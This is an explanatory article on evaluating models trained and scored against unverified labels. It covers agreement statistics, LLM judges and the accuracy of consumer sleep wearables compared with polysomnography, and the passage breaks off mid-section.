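# Training and evaluating models when the measuring instrument itself is unverified

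## What it means for a measuring instrument to be unverified

Supervised machine learning depends on labels, the recorded answers that a model learns to reproduce and that developers later use to score it. Labels may come from a technician, a sensor, a test suite or another model. All of these sources make mistakes, and in many projects nobody has measured how often. Developers still train models on these labels, and often score them against more labels from the same source. The resulting score measures how often the model agrees with the source, not how often it is correct.

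In *Feasibility of In-Ear Single-Channel ExG*, Lepold, Leichtle and colleagues (2025) built an earpiece that picks up electrical signals from inside the ear. Eleven people wore it with an Apple Watch Ultra while sleeping at home, for 15 nights in total. The watch assigned a sleep stage to each 30-second epoch, and no sleep laboratory recorded the same nights to check those stages. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the watch's stage from the ear signal. On people whose data was not used in training, the classifier matched the watch on 90.5% of epochs when distinguishing awake from asleep, and on 65.1% when choosing among four stages.

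*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software for grading text against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. In one experiment, a Google model, Gemini-3-Flash, graded the responses of a much smaller model, and reinforcement learning trained the smaller model to produce responses that earned higher grades. Gemini also graded the smaller model's responses to 81 held-out prompts, where the average grade rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This rise in Gemini's grades may or may not reflect an improvement in how well the smaller model follows instructions.

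### Target, instrument and reference

The *target* is the quantity we want to know, such as whether the sleeper was awake at 3:10 or whether an answer is correct. An *instrument* is anything that assigns a value, called a *label*, to the target. The watch and its algorithm together form an instrument, as do Gemini and its rubric. A language model used as an instrument is a *judge*. An instrument is *unverified* when we don't know its error rates on the items being labeled.

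A *reference* is a more trusted instrument used to check another. For sleep, it is usually polysomnography (PSG), an overnight laboratory recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone that a technician scores by eye. A *verified sample* is a set of items labeled by both the instrument and the reference. A model's *measured score*, such as the 90.5% above, is its agreement with the instrument's labels, and its *true accuracy* is its agreement with the target itself.

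Published work uses looser terms. Lepold and colleagues call the watch's output "ground truth", and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a more capable language model the "gold-standard" judge. These terms describe an instrument's role in a study and aren't evidence that the instrument is right.

### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

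One number is rarely enough to describe an instrument's errors. Suppose a wristband and a sleep laboratory both label the same 1,000 epochs, and suppose for the moment that the laboratory never errs. The counts are invented:

| | Truly asleep | Truly awake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band's label: asleep | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Band's label: awake | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The band is right on 895 epochs, or 89.5%, which is fewer than the 900 that a band with no sensor would get right by printing "asleep" all night.

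Two separate rates expose the difference. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive items that the instrument labels positive; taking "asleep" as positive, it is 855/900, or 0.95. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative items that it labels negative, here 40/100, or 0.40. *Youden's J* is their sum minus one:

J = 0.95 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.35

J is the difference between the percentage of epochs the band labels "asleep" when the wearer is asleep (95%) and when the wearer is awake (60%). A perfect instrument has a J of 1. The sensorless band has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0, because it always prints "asleep".

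In the ear study, the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.929 and a specificity of 0.611, for a J of 0.54, when the watch's labels were treated as the truth. Those rates and the overall agreement of 90.5% imply that the watch labelled about 92% of the epochs asleep, so a program that always answered "asleep" would have agreed with the watch more often than the classifier did. The classifier had clearly learned something about the watch's labels, but these rates only compare it with the watch. They don't measure the watch's own sensitivity or specificity on those 15 nights.

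### The metrologists' distinctions

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a settled vocabulary for describing whether an instrument is verified. The *International vocabulary of metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012) distinguishes several properties that people conflate in ordinary speech.

*Precision* is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. *Trueness* is how closely their average, over an unlimited number of repeats, would come to a reference value. A band that overstates every night's sleep by 40 minutes has excellent precision but poor trueness. The constant 40 minutes is a systematic error, which repeating the measurement doesn't reveal. *Accuracy* is how close a measured value is to the true value, so poor precision and poor trueness both reduce it. According to the vocabulary, the true value is unknowable in practice, so accuracy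 has to be estimated by comparison with a reference.

*Calibration* relates an instrument's readings to values provided by measurement standards, then uses that relation to turn later readings into results. It differs from *verification*, which means providing objective evidence that an item meets specified requirements, and from *validation*, which is verification against requirements that suit an intended use. The vocabulary's example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which someone may also validate for human serum. The second use needs its own evidence. Similarly, Rao and Callison-Burch found 78% to 81% agreement between Gemini's verdicts and human graders' on college chemistry answers, but that figure doesn't measure agreement on the instruction-following prompts in their training experiment.

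Machine learning uses "validation" and "calibrated" differently from metrology, which causes confusion. A "validation score" is a score on held-out data, whatever the quality of the labels, and a "calibrated" model is one whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Gemini's validation score of 0.795 is not evidence of validation in the metrologists' sense.

These borrowed terms don't fit every case, because JCGM defines measurement as applying to quantities and not to properties without a magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. Minutes of sleep are a quantity, but "REM sleep" and "correct answer" are categories. For categories, sensitivity and specificity take the place of trueness.

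### Four arrangements of training and test labels

We call a set of labels verified if it comes from a reference, or from an instrument whose error rates on that kind of item are known from a verified sample. A project uses one set of labels to train and another to test, and each may be verified or unverified, which gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Training labels | Test labels | What a high measured score supports |
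|---|---|---|---|
| Both verified | Verified | Verified | The model is accurate on items like those in the test |
| Test verified | Unverified | Verified | The model is accurate, whatever was wrong with its training labels |
| Training verified | Verified | Unverified | The model agrees with an instrument it did not learn from |
| Neither verified | Unverified | Unverified | The model reproduces the instrument's labels |

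In some sleep research, the training and test sets are both verified. *A robust generalizable device-agnostic deep learning model for sleep-wake determination* (2025) describes a model that infers sleep and wakefulness from wrist movement. It was checked against simultaneous polysomnography (PSG) in adults of diverse ages, with and without sleep disorders, and across three makes of device. *Self-supervised learning of accelerometer data provides new insights for sleep* used PSG stages for each 30-second window as training labels and split the data for its internal tests by person, so that no one's nights appeared in both the training and test data. A high score in such a study is evidence that the model classifies sleep accurately, within the limits of PSG's own errors and for people like those in the sample.

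When only the test labels are verified, a good test score can still be trusted. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same base model on rubric scores from each of five language-model judges in turn. One of its tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with an expert answer key. The key doesn't depend on any of the five judges, so a model that does well on it has learned some science even if its judge was erratic. The judges can also be compared this way, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores. A low score is harder to interpret because the training labels, the model or the training method may be at fault.

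Rao and Callison-Burch also ran a test of this kind. They used Gemini's grades to train a model, then scored it on IFEval, a benchmark where a short program can check whether the model followed each instruction, such as a rule about punctuation. Scores held steady or improved on eight of nine instruction types, though the overall gain was not statistically significant. The program's checks are trustworthy, but they cover less than the researchers wanted to measure, which is a common limitation of using verifiable items.

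The reverse arrangement arises when a model leaves the laboratory. *The Virtual Sleep Lab* reports a model that uses the intervals between heartbeats to classify sleep into four stages, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.69. As a proof of principle, the researchers then applied it in an online sleep-training programme and found that its estimates of sleep length and fragmentation correlated with users' daily reports, which nobody had verified. The model wasn't trained on those reports, so it can't have learned to imitate them, and the correlation is therefore some evidence that the model works. It is unclear how strong that evidence is, because people who spend longer in bed will tend both to report more sleep and to lie still for longer. If the correlation had been weak, the fault might have been in the reports rather than the model.

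In the two opening cases, neither the training set nor the test set is verified. The same is true of *SleepMore* (Zakaria, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2022), an older system that infers when students sleep from the WiFi activity of their phones and laptops. The team trained and tested it on the output of an Oura ring, which they rightly call a baseline. For predictions the system made with enough confidence, its sleep statistics were statistically indistinguishable from the ring's. This result shows that WiFi logs can stand in for an Oura ring for measuring how long someone slept, but any errors in the ring's measurements carry over to the result.

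A high score here can reflect high true accuracy or faithful copying of the instrument's mistakes, and the score can't distinguish the two. If the ear sensor correctly detected a period of wakefulness that the watch had missed, it would lose points. Changing the instrument at test time is a partial check. When Rao and Callison-Burch had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, grade fresh responses from before and after training, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant. They treat the result as inconclusive because the responses had changed along with the judge.

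### Why neither set is verified so often

Part of the reason is that most developers hold back a share of the data they already have as a test set, rather than collecting one separately. If a watch produced the labels for that data, the test labels came from the watch too.

The reason is that references are expensive. PSG needs a clinic, a lot of equipment and trained staff, and Lepold and colleagues say they chose the watch over PSG because it balances accuracy with usability in an unsupervised home. Zakaria and colleagues followed 46 students for four weeks, and no sleep laboratory would take on well over a thousand person-nights for a WiFi experiment. Cheaper references have other drawbacks. *From Verbal Reports to Personalized Activity Trackers* labels older adults' everyday activities by combining their spoken reports with data from a tracker on the thigh. This improved data quality,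 but some data were lost, and both the researchers and the participants had to put in considerable effort. A language-model judge costs almost nothing by comparison. In the *Autorubric* experiment, Gemini graded roughly 12,800 responses (five passes over some 320 prompts, with eight responses to each) for about $12.

Sometimes the reference exists but comes too late. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *ValueBlindBench*, study language models that write justifications for investment decisions. Returns may take years to show whether a decision was good, and even then a sound decision can lose money through bad luck, but developers have to choose among models now. Chang and colleagues also treat a panel of human experts as another instrument that needs testing, not as the reference, because experts don't know the outcome either and may give too much weight to polished presentation.

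For some targets, a reference may never become available. No later event settles whether a poem was well written, for example. Evaluators can collect more opinions, but then they can reasonably ask whether the target is anything more than those opinions.

### Poor quality and unknown quality

An unverified instrument may be excellent, and verification can show that an instrument is poor. Unverified instruments and poor ones need to be handled differently, and an instrument known to be poor is often more useful than an unverified one.

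JCGM's vocabulary notes that a correction can compensate for a systematic error once the error is known. The wristband in the table shows how. Let *q* be the share of epochs that the band labels asleep and *p* the true share. The band's "asleep" labels come partly from real sleep and partly from missed wakefulness:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / J

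The band labelled 91.5% of epochs asleep. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40, the formula returns (0.915 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.35, which is 0.90, the true share. The band misses most wakefulness and still yields the right total. (It does not reveal *which* 60 of its "asleep" labels are wrong. And a J of zero defeats the method, since the formula then divides by zero.)

The same reading is ambiguous when it comes from a band whose specificity nobody has measured. Published figures vary widely. Lepold and colleagues cite Apple's own finding that its watch detects 76% of wake epochs, and an independent study of an older model that found 26%. If sensitivity stays at 0.95, a reading of 91.5% asleep on an eight-hour night corresponds to about 24 minutes awake using Apple's figure and 80 minutes using the independent one. The band's output gives no reason to prefer either estimate, and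 more nights of data from the same band would have the same ambiguity.

Chang and colleagues describe an unvalidated language-model judge as an instrument "with unknown calibration" and say that using one in place of a missing outcome "replaces a known noise source with an unknown bias". Investment returns are a very poor instrument over short periods, but analysts know roughly how noisy they are and can calculate how many years of returns a conclusion needs. They can't do a similar calculation for the judge until someone has measured its errors.

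## Why agreement and repeatability do not establish validity

Without a reference, developers can still easily check whether an instrument's results change when it measures the same items again, or how often its labels match a second instrument's. Many papers cite one of these results as evidence that a judge or a device works.

The first check measures *repeatability*, which many fields call reliability and which corresponds to precision in metrology. The second measures *agreement*. *Validity* is how well a result reflects the target. Both checks compare labels with other labels, so neither calculation includes the target.

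### A heavy scale and two clocks

If a bathroom scale always reads 5 kg heavy, a person who weighs 70 kg will read 75 kg every time. The readings are perfectly repeatable but all wrong, and averaging them doesn't help because the error is systematic, like the constant 40 minutes in the previous section. Ancient water clocks are a real example. NIST, the US standards agency, describes them as stable and reproducible but not necessarily accurate without calibration.

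The scale is still valid for some purposes. If its owner loses 3 kg, it will show a loss of 3 kg.

Suppose a house has two clocks and no other source of the time. Every morning the owner sets the hall clock by the kitchen clock, and every evening the kitchen clock by the hall clock. The clocks always agree to within a few seconds, but both may be 40 minutes slow. If the owner had set one by a radio signal and the other by the sun, their agreement would be good evidence that both were right, because two separate procedures are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount. The value of agreement as evidence depends on how the two instruments came to agree, which can't be determined from the agreement figure alone.

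Bad results on agreement and repeatability checks are more informative than good ones. When two raters give opposite yes-or-no labels to an item, one of them is wrong, so raters who disagree on 15% of items can't average better than 92.5% accuracy. But their average could be as low as 7.5% if both are wrong on every item they agree about. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats repeatable results as necessary for validity, because readings that mostly reflect chance reveal little about the thing being measured.

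### Kappa and agreement by luck

Even as a measure of agreement, the raw percentage can mislead, because raters who use one label most of the time will often match by luck. Suppose two raters each label 200 answers "good" or "bad":

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: good | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| Rater A: bad | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 170 answers, or 85%, and each says "good" 80% of the time. If they had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "good" on 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of answers and "bad" on 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%. The raters beat it by 17 percentage points, out of a possible 32. Kappa is that fraction. With *p*ₒ for observed agreement and *p*ₑ for chance agreement,

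κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance. The hypothetical wristband from the previous section agreed with the laboratory on 89.5% of epochs, which gives a kappa of 0.38. The band with no sensor agreed on 90%, but its kappa is 0. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend this correction for chance to more than two raters, and alpha also handles graded scales and missing ratings.

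Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for errors the raters share. If two clocks were slow by the same amount and each reported only whether it was before or after noon, their kappa would be 1 however slow they were. What kappa is evidence for depends on the second rater. When sleep researchers compute kappa between a wearable and polysomnography, it is evidence of the wearable's validity, but the same kappa between two judges shows only that they judge alike.

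### When one label is rare

The standard objection to kappa is that it falls when one label is rare, even if the instrument hasn't changed. For example, a judge that flags harmful answers with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95 agrees with a perfect key on 95% of answers, whatever share of them is harmful. But kappa is 0.90 when half the answers are harmful and 0.41 when 2% are.

In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) report that three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. Nearly all the trials had randomized individuals. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04.

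Statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa that define chance agreement differently. PABAK, or prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, fixes chance agreement at one half when there are two labels, so it equals 2pₒ − 1. Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of items that raters give one of the two labels, averaged across raters. For the 200 answers above, kappa is 0.53, PABAK is 0.70 and AC1 is 0.78. In the trial data AC1 was 0.88, and Zec and colleagues suggest that it might always be the better choice.

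That advice goes too far. The wristband with no sensor scores an AC1 of 0.89 against the laboratory because agreement on the common label raises AC1 so much. Similarly, one of the three evaluators in the trial data labelled all 57 trials "individual", so the high AC1 there is compatible with a rater who can't recognize a community trial at all. The drop in kappa for the harm-flagging judge also reflects a real problem. When 2% of answers are harmful, the judge flags 68 of every 1,000 answers, and only 19 of those are harmful. The judge hasn't deteriorated, but its flags are much less useful on this set of answers because most of them are wrong.

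Switching statistics can also make agreement look better than it is. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 values can't be compared with kappa values or interpreted using kappa's usual verbal scale ("moderate", "substantial" and so on).

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 for its human annotators. The two annotators agreed on 184 of 200 pairs of answers meant to be equivalent (92%, AC1 = 0.918), and they called 183 of those 184 pairs equivalent. This supports the claim that most of the pairs were equivalent, but it is little evidence of whether the annotators would recognize a pair that wasn't.

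It is best to publish the table of counts beside kappa, because readers can compute any of these statistics from it. A paper without the table can instead give raw agreement, how often each rater used each label, and the agreement on each label separately. In the worked example, 91% of the "good" labels had a matching label from the other rater, but only 62.5% of the "bad" labels did. Sensitivity and specificity are better still, but unlike kappa, they require one of the raters to be a reference. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing judges by Youden's J or by balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and ranks judges in the same order as J. For the harm-flagging judge, J is 0.90 in both settings.

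### Bland–Altman analysis for quantities

Kappa measures agreement on categories. For quantities such as minutes of sleep, researchers often report a correlation, which is a poor measure of agreement. A scale that always reads too heavy by the same amount correlates perfectly with an accurate one. *Cardiac Output Monitoring*, a guide to reporting comparisons of heart monitors, rejects correlation because it describes the relationship between two sets of readings but doesn't measure the differences between them.

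Bland–Altman analysis, named after two statisticians, works on the differences. Both instruments measure the same items, and the analyst subtracts one reading from the other for each item. The average difference is the *mean bias*. The *limits of agreement* are

mean bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between the limits. The analyst also plots each difference against the average of the two readings to see whether the differences change with the size of the quantity.

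Suppose a band and a sleep laboratory measure the same five nights, and the band's totals differ from the laboratory's by +60, −50, +40, −60 and +10 minutes. The overestimates and underestimates cancel, so the mean bias is zero, but the differences have a standard deviation of about 53 minutes, which puts the limits of agreement at roughly −105 and +105 minutes. Five nights are too few for a real study, but if the pattern held, the band would give a good average over many nights and a nearly useless figure for any one of them. By contrast, the heavy scale has a mean bias of 5 kg and both its limits are also 5 kg, so subtracting 5 kg corrects every reading.

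A mean bias of zero can hide errors that vary with the value being measured. Suppose a sleep-tracking band overestimates poor sleepers' sleep by 40 minutes and underestimates good sleepers' sleep by 40 minutes. Its mean bias is zero in a sample with equal numbers of each, but 40 minutes in an insomnia clinic, and averaging more patients won't remove it. An example in *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI, shows a similar pattern. One method read 27 units lower than the other on average, with limits of agreement of about −95 and +41, but the differences scattered around zero at low values and turned negative at high ones. *Reliability Associated with the Measurement of Continuous Variables in Veterinary Medicine* says that a single mean bias isn't meaningful when the spread of points changes in this way. Fitting a line to the differences is a common test for this pattern.

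How narrow the limits of agreement need to be depends on the use. An error of 30 minutes may not matter in a survey of a city's sleep but could matter a great deal when adjusting one patient's treatment. The analysis also doesn't show which instrument is at fault, since wide limits may come from a noisy reference. Nor do narrow limits show that either instrument is correct, because two clocks set to the same wrong time would have a mean bias and limits of almost zero.

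### Judges that repeat themselves

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured repeatability, agreement and bias in the same judges. The study tested 21 language models from nine providers in 118 runs, which produced about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers that human experts had also judged, JudgeBench supplied 350 items labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which one response is marked as better. One protocol compared the judges' verdicts with the benchmark's labels. Another ran most of the judges three to five times on the same MT-Bench and JudgeBench items. A third presented each MT-Bench pair in both orders to test whether the judge favoured the answer in one position.

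On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with the human experts exceeded its kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.51, and its raw agreement was 84.9%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to kappa's correction for chance agreement and recommend reporting kappa as the main figure.

Chance agreement alone can't explain a gap that large. The paper puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.77 for 84.9% raw agreement. A kappa of 0.51 requires chance agreement of about 69%. The most likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Human experts could call an MT-Bench comparison a tie, and the paper excludes those comparisons from raw agreement but appears to include them in kappa. A judge that handles ties badly would then have a lower kappa but the same raw agreement. RewardBench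 has no ties, so its average gap of about 10 points is a better guide to the effect of the chance correction alone.

The results on repeatability are easier to interpret. Norman and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha across the repeated runs, and measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in the first position. An unbiased judge would score zero, since every answer appeared once in each position. Two judges combined repeatability above 0.95 with position bias above 0.10:

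| Judge | Repeatability on MT-Bench | Position bias on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.841 |

Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most repeatable judge in the study and also the most biased by position. On JudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 37% of items. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable and far better on the other measures, so high repeatability doesn't indicate whether a judge in this study is good or bad.

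Position bias is a systematic error that developers can find without a reference by swapping the order of the answers, because the order doesn't change which answer is better. But swapping won't expose a false fact about chemistry that a judge has learned, because the judge will apply it in both orders.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined repeatability alone by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of good answers on 29 tasks, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that task. About a third of the tasks produced no changes, while more than a quarter had rates above 20%. Because the order of the answers varied between trials, some of this inconsistency may be position bias. At temperature zero, which minimizes randomness in a model's output, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Even so, rewording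 the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

Yagubyan recommends repeated voting and calculates that, on average, the majority of 11 trials matches the 50-trial majority 95% of the time. The paper calls the remaining mismatches "incorrect", but Yagubyan had no answer key or human verdicts for these tasks. Eleven votes recover the judge's usual verdict even if that verdict is wrong, just as a scale that reads heavy gives the same wrong weight each time.

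### Judges that agree with each other

Using several judges from different companies can be a stronger check if their errors are independent. The two judges in Yagubyan's study preferred the same answer on 76% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.51, but both came from the same company.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies and three senior law students grade a model's analyses of human-rights cases. The models agreed with one another on how thorough each step was (alpha 0.41) far more than the students did (0.09), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges are reliable but not valid. The students' scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, though, because they clustered near the top of the scale. This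 clustering lowers alpha, just as a rare label lowers kappa, and leaves little variation for a judge's scores to correlate with. We'd therefore expect a weak correlation even from a fairly good judge.

*M-GATE (2026)*, a multilingual benchmark, avoids part of this problem by drawing its validation sample evenly across the range of scores. Its human annotators were reasonably consistent, with an alpha of 0.69, and its three judges were more consistent, at 0.82. The average correlation was about 0.83 between two judges and 0.65 between a judge and a human. The judges therefore share something that the humans don't, which could be a skill or a bias.

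In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information (2026)*, four judges and two clinicians assessed whether 50 medical answers expressed enough uncertainty. When the judges disagreed with the stricter clinician, all four were more often too lenient than too strict. GPT-5.5 was too lenient in 16 cases and too strict in 1, while Grok, the least lopsided, was too lenient in 10 and too strict in 4. A majority vote can't cancel errors that are mostly in the same direction. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient, so how much of the judges' leniency counts as error depends on which clinician is right.

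## How accurate consumer wearables are, and how accurate their reference is

Unlike many other unverified instruments, sleep trackers can be checked epoch by epoch against a reference, polysomnography (PSG). Several teams have done this, and others have tested the reference itself by having several technicians score the same PSG recordings.

### How a wristband infers sleep stages

Sleep scientists define sleep stages mainly by brain activity, which a wristband can't record. A PSG scorer labels each 30-second epoch as wake, REM sleep or one of three non-REM stages: N1, the drifting-off stage; N2; and N3, or deep sleep, which has large, slow brain waves. Most wearables merge N1 and N2 into "light sleep".

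The band has to infer sleep stages from two indirect signals. An accelerometer records movement, and an optical sensor tracks the pulse by shining light into the skin and measuring how the returning light varies with blood volume. People move more when awake, and the pulse tends to be slow and steady in deep sleep and less regular in REM sleep. An algorithm uses these tendencies to assign a stage to each epoch, and most manufacturers keep their algorithms secret.

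*Performance of the Verily Study Watch for measuring sleep compared to polysomnography* (Saeb, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) outlines one such algorithm. A neural network uses pulse rate and movement to estimate the probability of each of four stages every 30 seconds. Its developers trained it on 10,000 nights of PSG-labelled data from two public datasets, then fine-tuned it on 30 nights from a laboratory at SRI, a research institute in California.

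Wearables tend to miss quiet wakefulness because someone lying awake without moving produces sensor readings much like a sleeper's. They also overuse the "light sleep" label. Movement and heart rate in light sleep fall between those of wakefulness and deep sleep, so the label is a natural default when the signals are unclear.

### Six devices in one laboratory

In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025) tested 62 adults at Antwerp University Hospital. Some were healthy and others had suspected sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Each person spent one night under PSG while wearing two to four of the devices. In the table, kappa covers all the stages, while sensitivity and specificity treat "asleep" as positive.

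| Device | People | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Average error in total sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 20 | 0.53 | 96% | 52% | +20 min |
| Fitbit Sense | 37 | 0.42 | 93% | 49% | +6 min |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 39 | 0.41 | 92% | 48% | +11 min |
| Whoop 4.0 | 40 | 0.37 | 94% | 40% | +24 min |
| Withings Scanwatch | 41 | 0.22 | 94% | 31% | +40 min |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 25 | 0.21 | 96% | 29% | +38 min |

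Every device detected more than 90% of sleep epochs, but the best detected only about half of the wake epochs. The Garmin recorded an average of 4 minutes awake after people first fell asleep, while PSG recorded 42. The Garmin failed to produce a complete record for 18 of the 43 people who wore it, and the Apple Watch failed for 15 of 35, so the figures for those two devices come from fewer people.

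Schyvens and colleagues note that researchers usually accept an average error of less than 30 minutes in total sleep. The Fitbit Sense's average error is well within that range, but its limits of agreement are 125 minutes too little and 137 minutes too much. A hospital could use it to estimate the average sleep of a large group of similar patients, but a single patient's total could be off by two hours.

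### One night through the Fitbit Sense's error matrix

Specificity doesn't show which stages a device confuses. For that, Schyvens and colleagues report an error matrix, which gives the percentage of epochs in each true stage that the device assigned to each of its own categories. Here are the Fitbit Sense's percentages applied to a night of 80 minutes awake, 260 in light sleep, 70 in deep sleep and 90 in REM sleep, which is close to the average night of the people who wore it. (Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

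| PSG stage | Device: wake | Device: light | Device: deep | Device: REM | True minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | 39 | 32 | 2 | 7 | 80 |
| Light | 20 | 191 | 24 | 25 | 260 |
| Deep | 3 | 28 | 36 | 4 | 70 |
| REM | 5 | 27 | 2 | 55 | 90 |
| Device's total | 67 | 278 | 64 | 91 | 500 |

The device reports 64 minutes of deep sleep, close to the true 70, but only 36 of the 64 are actually deep. It misses 34 minutes of deep sleep, mostly by calling them light, and wrongly labels 28 other minutes as deep, most of which are light. These errors nearly cancel because there is so much light sleep that mislabeling a small percentage of it offsets missing about half of the deep sleep. The REM total is even closer, at 91 minutes against a true 90, but only 55 of the 91 are correct. A model trained on this device's labels would learn from the mislabeled minutes too.

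This cancellation depends on the mix of stages. Suppose one sleeper has 20 minutes of deep sleep and 310 of light, while another has 120 of deep and 210 of light, with wake and REM unchanged. If the same percentages apply to both, the device reports 43 minutes of deep sleep for the first sleeper, more than twice the true amount, and 85 for the second. The reported difference between them is 42 minutes, while the true difference is 100.

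In the figures Schyvens and colleagues report, four of the six wearables identified light sleep better than deep or REM sleep, although their abstract says all six did the opposite. The Fitbit Sense, for instance, correctly labelled 73% of light sleep, 61% of REM sleep and 51% of deep sleep.

### Older and newer studies

Researchers have long known that wearables can be accurate on average and still make large individual errors. *Validation of Fitbit Charge 2 Sleep and Heart Rate Estimates* (Stucky, Clark and colleagues, 2021) compared a Fitbit several generations old with portable PSG in the homes of 59 shift-working police officers and paramedics. The Fitbit's average for total sleep was within 4 minutes of the PSG average, but the limits of agreement extended more than three hours in each direction.

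The Charge 2 also overestimated time awake after falling asleep, by 37 minutes on average, whereas all six devices tested in Antwerp underestimated it. This may be partly because Stucky and colleagues had set the Fitbit to "sensitive", which counts small movements as waking. So even the direction of a device's error may not carry over from one study to another.

Stucky and colleagues found two further problems that would have been hard to notice without a second instrument. The gap between the Fitbit's clock and the PSG recorder's grew from about 2 minutes to 7.5 during the study, so a direct comparison would have matched each epoch with the wrong one. The team corrected this by lining up the two heart-rate traces. The number of deep and REM episodes recorded by the Fitbit also jumped abruptly at episode lengths of about four and a half minutes. Real sleep has no such jump, and they suspect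 that the algorithm handles shorter episodes differently.

Newer studies report better agreement, mostly in healthier people. Robbins, Weaver and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Three Commercial Wearable Devices for Sleep Tracking in Healthy Adults*, tested 35 volunteers aged 20 to 50 for one night. Kappa across four sleep stages was 0.65 for the Oura ring, 0.60 for the Apple Watch Series 8 and 0.55 for the Fitbit Sense 2. The team obtained the ring's epoch-by-epoch data from Oura. Saeb and colleagues found a kappa of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.70 for the Verily watch in 41 adults without sleep disorders.

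Verily staff ran that last study with SRI, the institute that had supplied the 30 nights for fine-tuning. They tested the watch on different nights, which rules out simple memorization. But fine-tuning had adapted the algorithm to recordings from the same laboratory, and perhaps to its scoring habits, so we expect somewhat lower agreement elsewhere.

Both the Antwerp study and the study by Robbins and colleagues tested the Apple Watch Series 8, which helps separate the effect of the device from that of the volunteers. In both studies, the watch detected 52% of wake epochs and about 51% of deep-sleep epochs. The wake figure is midway between the 76% that Apple reported and the 26% that an independent team found for an older model. REM detection varied more, at 69% in Antwerp and 83% in Robbins and colleagues' healthy volunteers, so only some of the watch's error rates carried over to new people.

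Robbins and colleagues also found that nightly totals were much worse at distinguishing between people than you would expect from the kappas. The Oura ring's average for deep sleep was 95 minutes, the same as PSG's. But the intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the ring and PSG gave every person the same total, was only 0.32. The ring's totals also varied less from person to person than PSG's (a standard deviation of 21 minutes against 35), much like the shrinking difference in the Fitbit example.

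Saeb and colleagues measured this compression by fitting a line to the Verily watch's errors. On that line, 20 minutes of deep sleep reads as about 59 minutes, and 120 minutes reads as about 82. Mistakes in the PSG scoring would exaggerate the effect somewhat, because they cause some of the unusually low PSG totals.

### How far PSG scorers agree

PSG scoring follows a detailed manual, but many epochs are borderline. For example, an epoch counts as N3 if large slow waves fill at least 20% of it, and two technicians can easily differ over whether they fill 18% or 22%.

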